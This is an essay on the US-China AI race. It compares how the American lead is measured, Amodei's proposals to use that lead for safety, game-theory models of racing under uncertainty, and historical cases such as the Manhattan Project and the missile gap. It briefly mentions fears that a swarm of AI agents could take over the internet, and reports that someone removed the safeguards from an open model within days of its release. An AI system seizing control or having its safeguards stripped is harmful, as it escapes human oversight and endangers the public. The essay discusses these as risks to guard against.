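The state's aims could also change after a company succeeds. ChinaTalk's writers imagined that a Chinese laboratory builds an exceptional model and the government keeps it for its own use, partly nationalizes the company and releases only a weakened version to the public. Schneider and two of his colleagues each gave this a 15% chance. Zakaria doubted that officials would recognize such a model in time. Zhang, who wrote the scenario, thought the internet regulator was close enough to the laboratories to know about a model before its release.

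## How large the American lead is and what it allows

A lead is the time the follower would need to reach what the leader can do now. Nobody can measure this directly because the follower has not caught up yet, so analysts estimate it by counting the months since the leader had a model as good as the follower's current best, comparing the two countries' best scores today, or comparing what goes into the models, above all chips. These methods give different answers for the United States and China, and the choice of method affects whether the United States appears able to slow down without losing its lead.

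### Months and points

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the earliest date on which a closed model had scored at least as high. In its snapshot of 17 June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, nine points above GLM-5.2.

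Companies release models every few weeks or months, so the leader's score rises in steps, and the follower's score rarely matches a step exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes three ways to handle this. Suppose the leader releases models scoring 150 in January and 158 in August, and the follower releases one scoring 151 in December.

- Matched with the next leading model above it, the follower is 4 months behind.
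- Matched with the next one below, it is 11 months behind.
- On a straight line between the leader's two scores, the leader would have passed 151 in late January, so the follower is about 10 months behind.

The blogger prefers fitted lines. The June snapshot used the next model above, which tends to make the lag look short.

Epoch AI reports that the top score on its index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, a lag of four months should correspond to roughly 5 points.

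In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which would be almost seven months of progress at the usual rate. Scores rise in steps as models are released, which may account for some of the discrepancy, and the leading models may have improved faster than usual that spring.

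### The gap with China

The four-month figure compares open models with closed ones, though it is often taken for China's lag. Some Chinese models are closed, and American companies such as Meta and Nvidia also publish weights, as Minval notes. For Chinese models of both kinds, Epoch AI finds an average lag of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. The two averages cover different periods, so the difference between them does not show that China has gained three months. The gap between open and closed models had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

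Results for hacking are similar. The UK's AI Security Institute put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, depending on the measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was the best open model at hacking on 16 October 2026 and matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Neither result measures general ability.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, declared the performance gap "effectively closed". Business Today (2026) reports that the best American model led by only 2.7% in March. How much time such a lead represents depends on how fast scores rise. If the leading model scored 155 on Epoch's index, for example, a model scoring 2.7% lower would be about 4 points behind, or three and a half months of progress. Stanford's figure comes from a different scale, so this conversion doesn't show how many months that lead represents.

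Most of the known distortions make the American lead look too small. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It also notes that testers who run open models through outside hosting companies may get a degraded version, which would make the gap look too large. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead to account for unreleased models, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese laboratories seem to release theirs quickly.

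| What is compared | Gap | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models and the best models overall (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average | Since 2023 |
| Open-weight and closed models (Epoch AI) | 4 months, 8 points | January–May 2026 |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking only (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months | October 2026 |
| Best American and best Chinese model (Business Today) | 2.7% | March 2026 |
| Computing power of the leading laboratories (ChinaTalk) | about 16 to 1 | 2026 |

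### What the chips imply

The last row of the table suggests a larger lead than the others. The Institute for Progress, a Washington research group whose work ChinaTalk relies on, estimated from past improvements that a sixteenfold advantage in computing power should put American laboratories about 13 months ahead. The observed lag is shorter, which the institute attributes mostly to distillation. It thinks distillation shortens China's lag by about six and a half months.

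ChinaTalk compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. Besides training on American models' answers, they can adopt methods that others have already proven and buy training data months later at a fraction of the price. On this account, the date measures China's lag with American help, about seven months, and the chips measure what the lag would be without it, 13 or 14 months.

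The estimate depends heavily on how much each doubling of computing power adds to the lead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each adds a little over three months. If that is right, American companies could leave half their chips idle and lose only about three months of their lead. Other writers start from smaller ratios. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses nine to one, which by the same arithmetic gives a lead of about ten months. It also considers what would happen if China pooled its chips and the United States could not. Four American companies sharing the American total equally would then each have little more than twice as much computing power as the single Chinese project.

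Anthropic says its new defenses have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defenses hold and distillation matters as much as the Institute for Progress thinks, Chinese models should start to fall further behind. ChinaTalk is cautious about that prediction because a laboratory can still learn from the code a model writes and the actions it takes, even when its reasoning is hidden.

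### How the German gap compares

Germany was years behind the United States at the end of the war. In February 1945, more than two years after Fermi's reactor first ran, Germany still had no working reactor and none of the plants needed to make a bomb.

The gap had opened quickly. In the spring of 1942, German and American reactor work was still about level. An accurate comparison at that point would have shown a close race, but it could not have predicted that German officials would soon refuse to fund the next stage.

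Germany was not a close rival when Americans later feared that it was ahead. China's models have stayed between four and 14 months behind American ones since 2023, which would make China a close rival even if Beijing had no interest in AGI. A critic who cites the German case can still argue that Washington misjudges China's aims, but not that Chinese capability is imaginary.

### Spending a lead on safety

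A leader who is far enough ahead can slow down without being overtaken and use the time to make the technology safer. In 2024, Aschenbrenner gave this as one of his reasons for wanting a single American project.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a related case that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but did not call for a single project. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because AI systems increasingly help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him, and he thought a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

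He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek whatever agreements with authoritarian ones they can verify. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, but did not ask for a halt to training. His reasoning favors saving a lead until late in the race. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers, whereas today's are worth studying.

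In passages that Qian quotes, Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party, allows. If they slow down more, projects associated with the party will pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible". According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he asked policymakers not to sell China advanced chips and to crack down on chip smuggling and unauthorized distillation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also called for limits on chipmaking equipment and better protection against model theft.

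His company, Anthropic, had pressed for such measures before. Tarun Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on its behalf that access to advanced chips was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has also written that America and its allies mainly need to avoid wasting their advantage. The company competes with Chinese developers, so these policies would help its business as well as its safety plans.

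### Whether the lead is long enough

If China keeps going at full speed, the extra time the United States can gain before China draws level equals its lead, however it spreads the slowdown. With a seven-month lead, American companies working at half speed would lose six months of progress a year, so China would draw level after 14 months. By then they would have gained seven months. If they worked at three-quarters speed, China would draw level after 28 months, and the gain would still be seven months.

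Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei, in a second essay that November, put the American lead at rarely more than six to 12 months. That is less than the year or two he wants, so on his own figures the United States has to lengthen its lead or China has to slow down too.

The United States could find it difficult to lengthen its lead. NDTV reports that the Trump administration has been open to selling China some advanced chips and has held back from harsher action against smuggling and distillation. China can retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which American industry needs for high-tech products, including missiles and drones.

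If Chinese laboratories depend on following American ones, an American delay might slow them too, by leaving them less to copy. ChinaTalk considers two kinds of delay. In the first, American companies keep developing models but release them perhaps six months later. Chinese laboratories would then lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the true gap might stay the same or widen. In the second, the US government limits the companies' computing power or their use of AI to automate research. This would shrink the American lead, but ChinaTalk does not expect it to disappear.

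By ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese models would probably catch up in seven to 14 months if American AI development stopped completely. It would take seven months if they kept improving at their present rate, and 14 if they had to rely on their own computing power. They would benefit less from following as they came closer, because there would be less left to copy.

Whether even 14 months would be enough depends on how hard the safety problem is. Replying for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) wrote in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States is serious. He would resume it only if negotiations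 failed, and then as slowly as the competition allowed.

Smaller safety measures would take much less time. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2%. The argument that safety measures would make America lose the race is therefore much weaker against testing requirements than against a pause of several years.

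### How a lead can go to waste

A trained model is a file, so if China stole the best American one, its lag by date would fall to zero almost at once. China would still have fewer chips to run the model and train the next one, so the United States would keep some of its advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Soviet spies helped to end the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted four years, far longer than a seven-month lead in models.

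Security can be a good use of a lead for this reason. Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. It also moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

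In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. This is some evidence against the objection that leaders never slow down. But one company's delay does not reduce the country's lead if another American company keeps going. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

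Governments have a poor record of slowing down when they learn that a rival is behind. The United States did not slow its missile program after learning that the missile gap was false, and it kept building the bomb after its investigators had found that Germany had none. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's call because he thinks the country must not lose its lead. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*).

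People who accept that a lead should be used to slow down may keep postponing the slowdown. When Qian asked in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody gave her a clear answer, and she inferred from American policy that the answer was always "larger". She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI. Advocates could answer her by stating in advance how large a lead they would need before agreeing to slow down, and how they would measure it.

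An American lead large enough to leave time for safety work could also give China more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state racing to superintelligence runs a serious risk of war unless its rivals fail to see the project's importance, cannot detect it, or believe they can still win. The last condition holds only if the race is close.

### A lead in what?

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination. He criticizes Amodei for treating models as decisive and neglecting manufacturing, energy, logistics and deployment. China leads in some of these areas. It made about 90% of the world's humanoid robots in 2025, according to Minval. In mid-September 2026, seven of the nine most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that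 gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese.

If wide use matters more than having the best model, the American lead offers less protection than Amodei thinks, but the United States would also lose less by giving up part of it. But Parrack points out that computing power also determines how many AI workers a country can run in its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces. By that measure, the United States could have much more capacity to use AI even while Chinese companies are ahead in actual use.

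The popularity of Chinese open models also limits how much an American slowdown can improve safety. For dangers such as hacking, the Chinese lag is roughly the time defenders have to prepare after an American company builds a dangerous ability and before anyone can download it. Safeguards on the open model may add little to that time, because other people can remove them. Within days of the release of GLM-5.3's weights, a developer posted a version without the safeguards.

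## What game theory says about racing on uncertain information

Belfield's advice to find out whether a race exists before joining it assumes that better information makes people safer. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can test this assumption. In some of its models of technology races, better information makes a disaster more likely, though the models are much simpler than any real contest.

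### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

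Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D and chooses safety level s.

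1. To overtake, the follower must make up the difference by cutting its own safety to just below s − D.
2. If it does this, it wins and succeeds with a probability of almost s − D, which is also its expected payoff.
3. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), or s − se.
4. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if se is greater than D. The leader can stay ahead as long as its safety is no higher than D/e.

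The paper gives the same result, capped at 1. A leader whose advantage is at least e can choose complete safety.

The paper assumes that the leader knows its true advantage, but the model can be extended to a leader who misjudges it. With e = 1 and a true lead of 0.5, the leader can choose safety of 0.5 and still win. If it believes its lead is only 0.1, it chooses safety of 0.1, which raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 90% without making it any more likely to win the race.

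A leader can also judge its rival's capability correctly but misjudge its aims. The paper gives all teams the same enmity, but the leader's calculation depends on the follower's enmity, because the follower decides whether overtaking is worth the risk. With a lead of 0.25 over a follower whose enmity is 0.25, the leader can choose complete safety and still stay ahead. If it wrongly thinks the follower's enmity is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.25, which carries a 75% chance of disaster. Americans who measure Chinese models correctly but misjudge Beijing's intentions could make this mistake.

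Advocates of racing worry more about overestimating the lead. If the leader believes it is ahead by 0.5 but is really ahead by 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just under 0.4.

A leader should not always plan for the smallest possible lead, however. Suppose that e = 1 and the leader doesn't know whether its lead is 0.1 or 0.5. If it chooses a safety level of 0.1, it is sure to win and its expected payoff is 0.1. If it chooses 0.5, it is sure to win only if its lead is 0.5, but its expected payoff in that case is 0.5. Choosing 0.5 is therefore better whenever there is more than a 20% chance that the lead is 0.5.

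### When knowing more is dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams whose capabilities vary at random, over a wide range in one column and a narrow range in the other. A team gains one point by dropping all its precautions, which matters much more when the range is narrow.

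| What the teams know | Capabilities from 0 to 2, enmity 1 | Capabilities from 0 to 0.5, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In the first column, teams that know nothing take no risks. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by half the size of the cut. It also makes a disaster more likely in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, and this loss is at least as large as the gain.

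A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, in case its rival is weak too, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When both teams' capabilities are public, the winner is reckless whenever the teams are close in capability, even if both are strong. Two teams are more likely to be close than to both be weak, so public information is the most dangerous case in the first column.

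In the second column, where the rivals are less hostile, public information is safer than private information. Knowing nothing is still safest, but it is hardly a practical policy, since a laboratory can't avoid knowing how good its own researchers are.

These results weaken Belfield's advice less than they seem to. The teams may not know the actual capabilities, but they hold no false beliefs, because they know the true range of capabilities and how likely each one is. The paper therefore compares knowledge with ignorance, whereas the Americans of 1943 had a false belief about Germany. Correcting a leader's false belief that its rival is close makes a disaster less likely, as in the extended example. But if the two sides really are close, learning this can make both more reckless.

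### Adding luck

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, whoever has the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck and applies the model to states developing a dangerous military technology. A state's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + exp(−m × its lead in score)), where m is called decisiveness. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 62% of the time if m is 1, 95% if m is 6 and over 99% if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the paper's results approach the D/e rule.

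Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when both decisiveness and enmity are high. In one set of simulations with enmity of 0.9, this happens once decisiveness reaches m = 6. Below that, states are safer knowing each other's capabilities, because weak states learn that they have little to gain from recklessness.

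The paper also considers races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Each state's own precautions then protect it less, so both states take fewer.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use historical cases to illustrate the role of information. They argue that Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet missile production because he expected the Americans to give up the race if they thought they were far behind. Instead, the United States, which did not know the real numbers, had more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1965. They think the Soviet Union might have prevented this buildup by credibly revealing its capabilities. South Africa, by contrast, had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without prompting its rivals to build their own.

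These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they don't test it. The missile gap also fits it only loosely, because American forecasters were wrong as well as uncertain, and this model doesn't allow for false beliefs about capability either.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give a more useful account of how a race's decisiveness changes. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much a given effort would achieve. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast when a bomb would be ready. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that the race had become more decisive and therefore more dangerous.

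They suggest that states that expect rapid progress will probably also believe that a race is decisive. They warn that unfounded hype about AI can encourage needless risks. Even a state that doesn't believe the race is decisive might cut corners because it thinks its rival does. Many American officials and executives now expect AI to speed up its own development. If they are right, publishing exact comparisons of the best American and Chinese models could do more harm than it would have a few years ago, because the two countries are only months apart.

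A large gap may not always make a race safer either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states use technologies they have not yet made safe. In this model, a follower that is only moderately hostile or not very capable holds back unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in the same model a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high, the opposite of what the D/e rule implies. One possible reason is that a bitter rival with little chance of winning has little to lose by taking risks.

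### Whether a false belief can start a race

In both main models, the teams are already racing and choose only how careful to be. Belfield asks whether a country should sprint at all, a decision game theorists usually describe with one of two games.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. A false belief about a rival's plans can cause a race only in a trust dilemma, because in a prisoner's dilemma a country would race even if it knew its rival was not racing.

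The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows that the contest could be either game. In its model, two countries each choose a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. The first to build AGI receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the normal pace while the other accelerates has a smaller chance, x, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the shared danger.

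If the rival keeps to the normal pace, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x. That gain is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but accelerating also brings a loss of c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is greater than c and a trust dilemma if it is smaller. If the rival is already accelerating, both countries lose c anyway, so it is always better to accelerate too.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so the gain from accelerating is 2. The table gives one country's expected payoff for a small danger and a larger one.

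| What the countries do | c = 1 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the normal pace | 6 | 6 |
| This country accelerates alone | 7 | 4 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 2 |
| The rival accelerates alone | 3 | 0 |

When c is 1, accelerating is always better, so a report that the rival has stopped would not change the decision. When c is 4, the payoffs imply that a country should accelerate only if the probability that its rival is accelerating is above 1 − (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c, which here is 50%. If c rises to 10, the threshold rises to 80%. As in the earlier calculation of when a sprint is worthwhile, a country needs stronger evidence about its rival when the technology is more dangerous.

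The RAND report also includes a game with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn ordinary returns from AI until then. Even with c = 1, both may keep to the normal pace if it earns more in the meantime. If each round has a 10% chance of bringing AGI, the normal pace has to earn over 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn over 1 more. Restraint becomes harder to maintain as AGI approaches, which is a reason to seek an agreement before the last stage of a race.

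### Which game the United States and China are playing

People who want the United States to sprint usually stress how much the winner would gain, which makes A − B large and a prisoner's dilemma more likely. Katzke and Futerman reply that the same assumption makes c large, because an AI system that could defeat any army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. They also argue that only a very sudden improvement could give one country such an advantage, and that a sudden improvement would leave little time to develop ways to control the system. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma.

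In the paper's example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. These numbers are corrected to match the paper's text, because the printed table appears to swap two payoffs, which would make holding back better even against a rival that was racing. With the corrected payoffs, a country should race only if it is at least 89% sure that its rival is racing. The payoffs are invented, so the 89% figure is not evidence about China, but it illustrates the paper's point that a treaty could work without perfect verification.

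They also give an example in which the decision to race depends on a belief about China. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese military dominance. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it should build. But if the true chance that China will build it is 5%, the United States has doubled its risk of catastrophe, from 5% to 10%, because it was wrong about China.

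*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, answers the claim that restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is well above 50%. If winning is as good as a disaster is bad, a prisoner's dilemma does become a trust dilemma at a 50% chance of disaster. But if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the change happens at 10%, because a 90% chance of gaining 1 balances a 10% chance of losing 9.

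This limit concerns whether a country would race against a rival that had stopped, so it does not depend on how bad it would be to lose to that rival. Fear of losing does affect how certain the country must be that the rival has stopped. One reader objected that leaders might value winning much more if they thought superintelligence could save them from aging and death.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. The choice between the two games depends on how likely and how bad a disaster would be, which can't be determined mathematically.

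The American bomb program looked like a trust dilemma while Germany was the reason for it, and more like a prisoner's dilemma once the United States continued without a German rival. But by then most of the money had been spent and Japan was still fighting, so the decision to continue does not show what Roosevelt would have done in 1942 with accurate intelligence about the German program.

In a trust dilemma, a country mainly needs to know whether its rival is sprinting. Knowing how good the rival's technology is matters less, and it can make close rivals reckless. An ideal inspection would therefore show that neither side was sprinting without revealing how close the race was. This is difficult, according to research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that Katzke and Futerman cite, because inspections thorough enough to prove that a state is keeping an agreement often expose military secrets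 too. Coe and Vaynman think this is the main reason arms control is so rare.

### What the models leave out

Nobody knows the values of e or c in these models for the United States and China, and estimates of the lead in months can't be converted into D. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so the two governments may disagree about which of them is ahead. The RAND model, however, assumes that both countries have the same information and assess the risks and rewards the same way.

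Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that in their model states cannot decide to spy, bluff or stay out of the race. The model also leaves out agreements and treats decisiveness as fixed, although they argue that decisiveness rose during the race for the atomic bomb. The simplest models have no sabotage or war, so a leader's only worry is that the follower will overtake it.

The assumption that less safety always means more speed may also be wrong. Abraham and colleagues suggest that rushing could cause minor accidents and a public backlash that slows development. A country that neglected safety might then lose its lead.

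The number of competitors also affects the risk. With capabilities from 0 to 2, full enmity and public information, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 42% chance of disaster for two teams and 67% for five. This supports Aschenbrenner's argument for merging the American companies, as long as the merger doesn't lead China to form a stronger rival project or make the two countries more hostile.

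Abraham and colleagues treat the two countries as identical, but they note that China may care more about adopting AI widely than about building it first. Suppose that c is 1 and that A − B is 8 for the United States but only 2 for China, because China can benefit from AI that others develop. The United States then gains 2 by accelerating, so it accelerates whatever China does. China gains only 0.5, which the danger outweighs, so it accelerates only if it expects the United States to. Both countries end up racing, and better American intelligence about China would not prevent this, because the United States would accelerate regardless.

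## How a race story keeps itself going

The claim that two countries are racing can do harm whether or not it is true. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), written in 2017, the year China published its plan to lead the world in AI, therefore considers the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race. Developers who believe a rival could overtake them may cut corners on safety, even if no rival is racing them. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that talk of a race already rewards speed over caution. It accepts that American superiority in AI has some benefit, but argues that the benefit is not enough to exempt AI from the cost-benefit analysis that other technologies get.

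Several things can keep a false race narrative alive after better evidence arrives, or even make it true. A sprint can provoke the rival into starting its own. Secrecy can keep contrary evidence from the people who would use it. Companies and government agencies can profit from the threat, and money already spent gives people a reason to carry on.

### How the American bomb led to the Soviet one

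Soviet spies in Britain learned of the MAUD committee's work in the autumn of 1941, and others later reported from inside the Manhattan Project. In April 1942 Georgy Flerov, the physicist who had noticed the silence in Western journals, wrote to Stalin urging work on a bomb. That September the Soviet government ordered its physicists to resume the uranium research that the German invasion had interrupted, and in 1943 it put Igor Kurchatov in charge. This was still a research program, and in the spring of 1944 Kurchatov's laboratory had fewer than a hundred staff, while the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000.

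Soviet leaders had reports of the American effort for years without starting a crash program. Their country was fighting for survival, and Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the reports might be a trick. The bombing of Hiroshima ended their hesitation, and two weeks later, on 20 August 1945, Stalin set up a special committee under Beria to build a bomb as fast as possible. The first Soviet bomb, tested four years later, closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, had passed the design to the Soviets.

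The American rush to beat a German program that did not exist had helped start a real race with the Soviet Union. The timing makes the link convincing, though the end of the war had also freed people and materials, and Stalin would probably have wanted a bomb eventually. The timing also suggests that a working weapon provoked the Soviet Union far more than news of the American effort to build one.

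### Whether an American sprint would provoke China

China's leaders could learn what an American superintelligence project was for from public statements. Amadori and colleagues collect statements from people who expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate the rest. Aschenbrenner writes that its military advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents", and that the United States should offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win. Amodei, in a 2024 essay, hoped for an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* identifies the promise of this kind of advantage as what drives the arms race. A Chinese leader who took these statements seriously would have a strong reason to respond, even if China had not been racing before.

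Chinese leaders may not take superintelligence seriously yet. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers without concrete evidence of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. If so, an American announcement might have as little effect as the spies' reports had on Stalin, and the dangerous moment would come when the project produced something nobody could dismiss.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who wrote that paper with Matthew Rendall, had already argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a country which holds back makes its opponents substantially less likely to race. People who favor a sprint can answer that China would race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it were certain that its opponent would race regardless, because they consider such certainty unrealistic.

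The earlier example of sprinting against a rival that may not be sprinting shows how much this disagreement matters. In that example, a rival's victory is a loss of 100 units, while a sprint is a loss of 10 and prevents 80% of the rival's victories. Suppose there is a 15% chance that the rival is sprinting.

1. Without a sprint, the expected cost is 15.
2. With a sprint that has no effect on the rival's plans, it is 10 + 20 × 0.15 = 13, so sprinting is slightly better.
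3. If the sprint raises the chance that the rival sprints to 60%, the expected cost is 10 + 20 × 0.6 = 22, so holding back is better.

If the chance is already above 30%, provocation can't reverse the decision, because the total loss from sprinting would reach only 30 even if it made the rival certain to sprint. If the sprint itself carries a loss of 40, because the technology is dangerous, provocation can reverse the decision at any starting chance from 50% to 60%. Provocation therefore matters most when the rival probably isn't racing and the case for sprinting is close. The calculation still understates the loss from sprinting, since it leaves out the added danger of two hurried programs instead of one.

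So far, the best evidence of provocation concerns chips. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls and China's responses keep escalating. According to Phenomenal World (2025), American restrictions on AI chips are at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. But a country can build its own chip industry without racing to superintelligence, and there is no visible sign that China is in such a race. Its latest five-year plan, released in March 2026, promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which is a sign of caution, according to Transformer.

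American rhetoric may also weaken people in China who want safety rules. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, a few days before the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai. The plan's first line says that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington research institute, heard a Chinese participant at the conference say that the plan made it very hard for those arguing for guardrails. That is one person's remark, but the effect is plausible, because an official who proposes restraint has to explain why the other side shows none.

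A rival that feared losing could also attack instead of racing. States have started preventive wars when they thought an enemy was about to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would readily do this, since both have nuclear weapons and neither could be sure of destroying the other's AI program. They worry more about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, because a race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* warns American laboratory heads that China might act pre-emptively if it believes their talk of domination.

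### Secrecy and the standing of doubters

Groves divided the Manhattan Project into compartments. Most people working on it did not know what they were making, and very few could have known what British intelligence thought of the German program. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that the country was probably in a race. He may have been sincere, since even Groves did not consider the question settled. But the congressmen, who were about to provide more money, had no way of learning that the British disagreed.

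Secrecy kept doubters inside the Manhattan Project from taking their case to outsiders or checking it with them, and Joseph Rotblat left without telling his colleagues why. In the late 1950s, secrecy restrained even President Dwight Eisenhower, who let public alarm over the missile gap continue rather than reveal the spy flights that gave him reason to doubt the gap existed.

These cases are good evidence that secrecy lets a mistaken belief persist among people who lack the facts, but weaker evidence that openness would have ended the sprint, since many scientists at Los Alamos knew by the end of 1944 that Germany had no bomb, and nearly all of them kept working.

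Most of the evidence about Chinese AI is public, and critics of the race narrative publish freely. In June 2026, Cambridge University's Bennett School released *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, an anthology of essays against the narrative. Secrecy has still played a part in sustaining it. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch." China specialists who might have disputed it were not part of the conversation.

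Even when the facts are public, doubters can lose standing because opponents question their loyalty. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI regulation at a panel in Washington with two Chinese scientists. Conservatives criticized him for "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, said lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Such attacks could easily deter a junior official or a researcher who needs a security clearance, though they did not silence Sanders.

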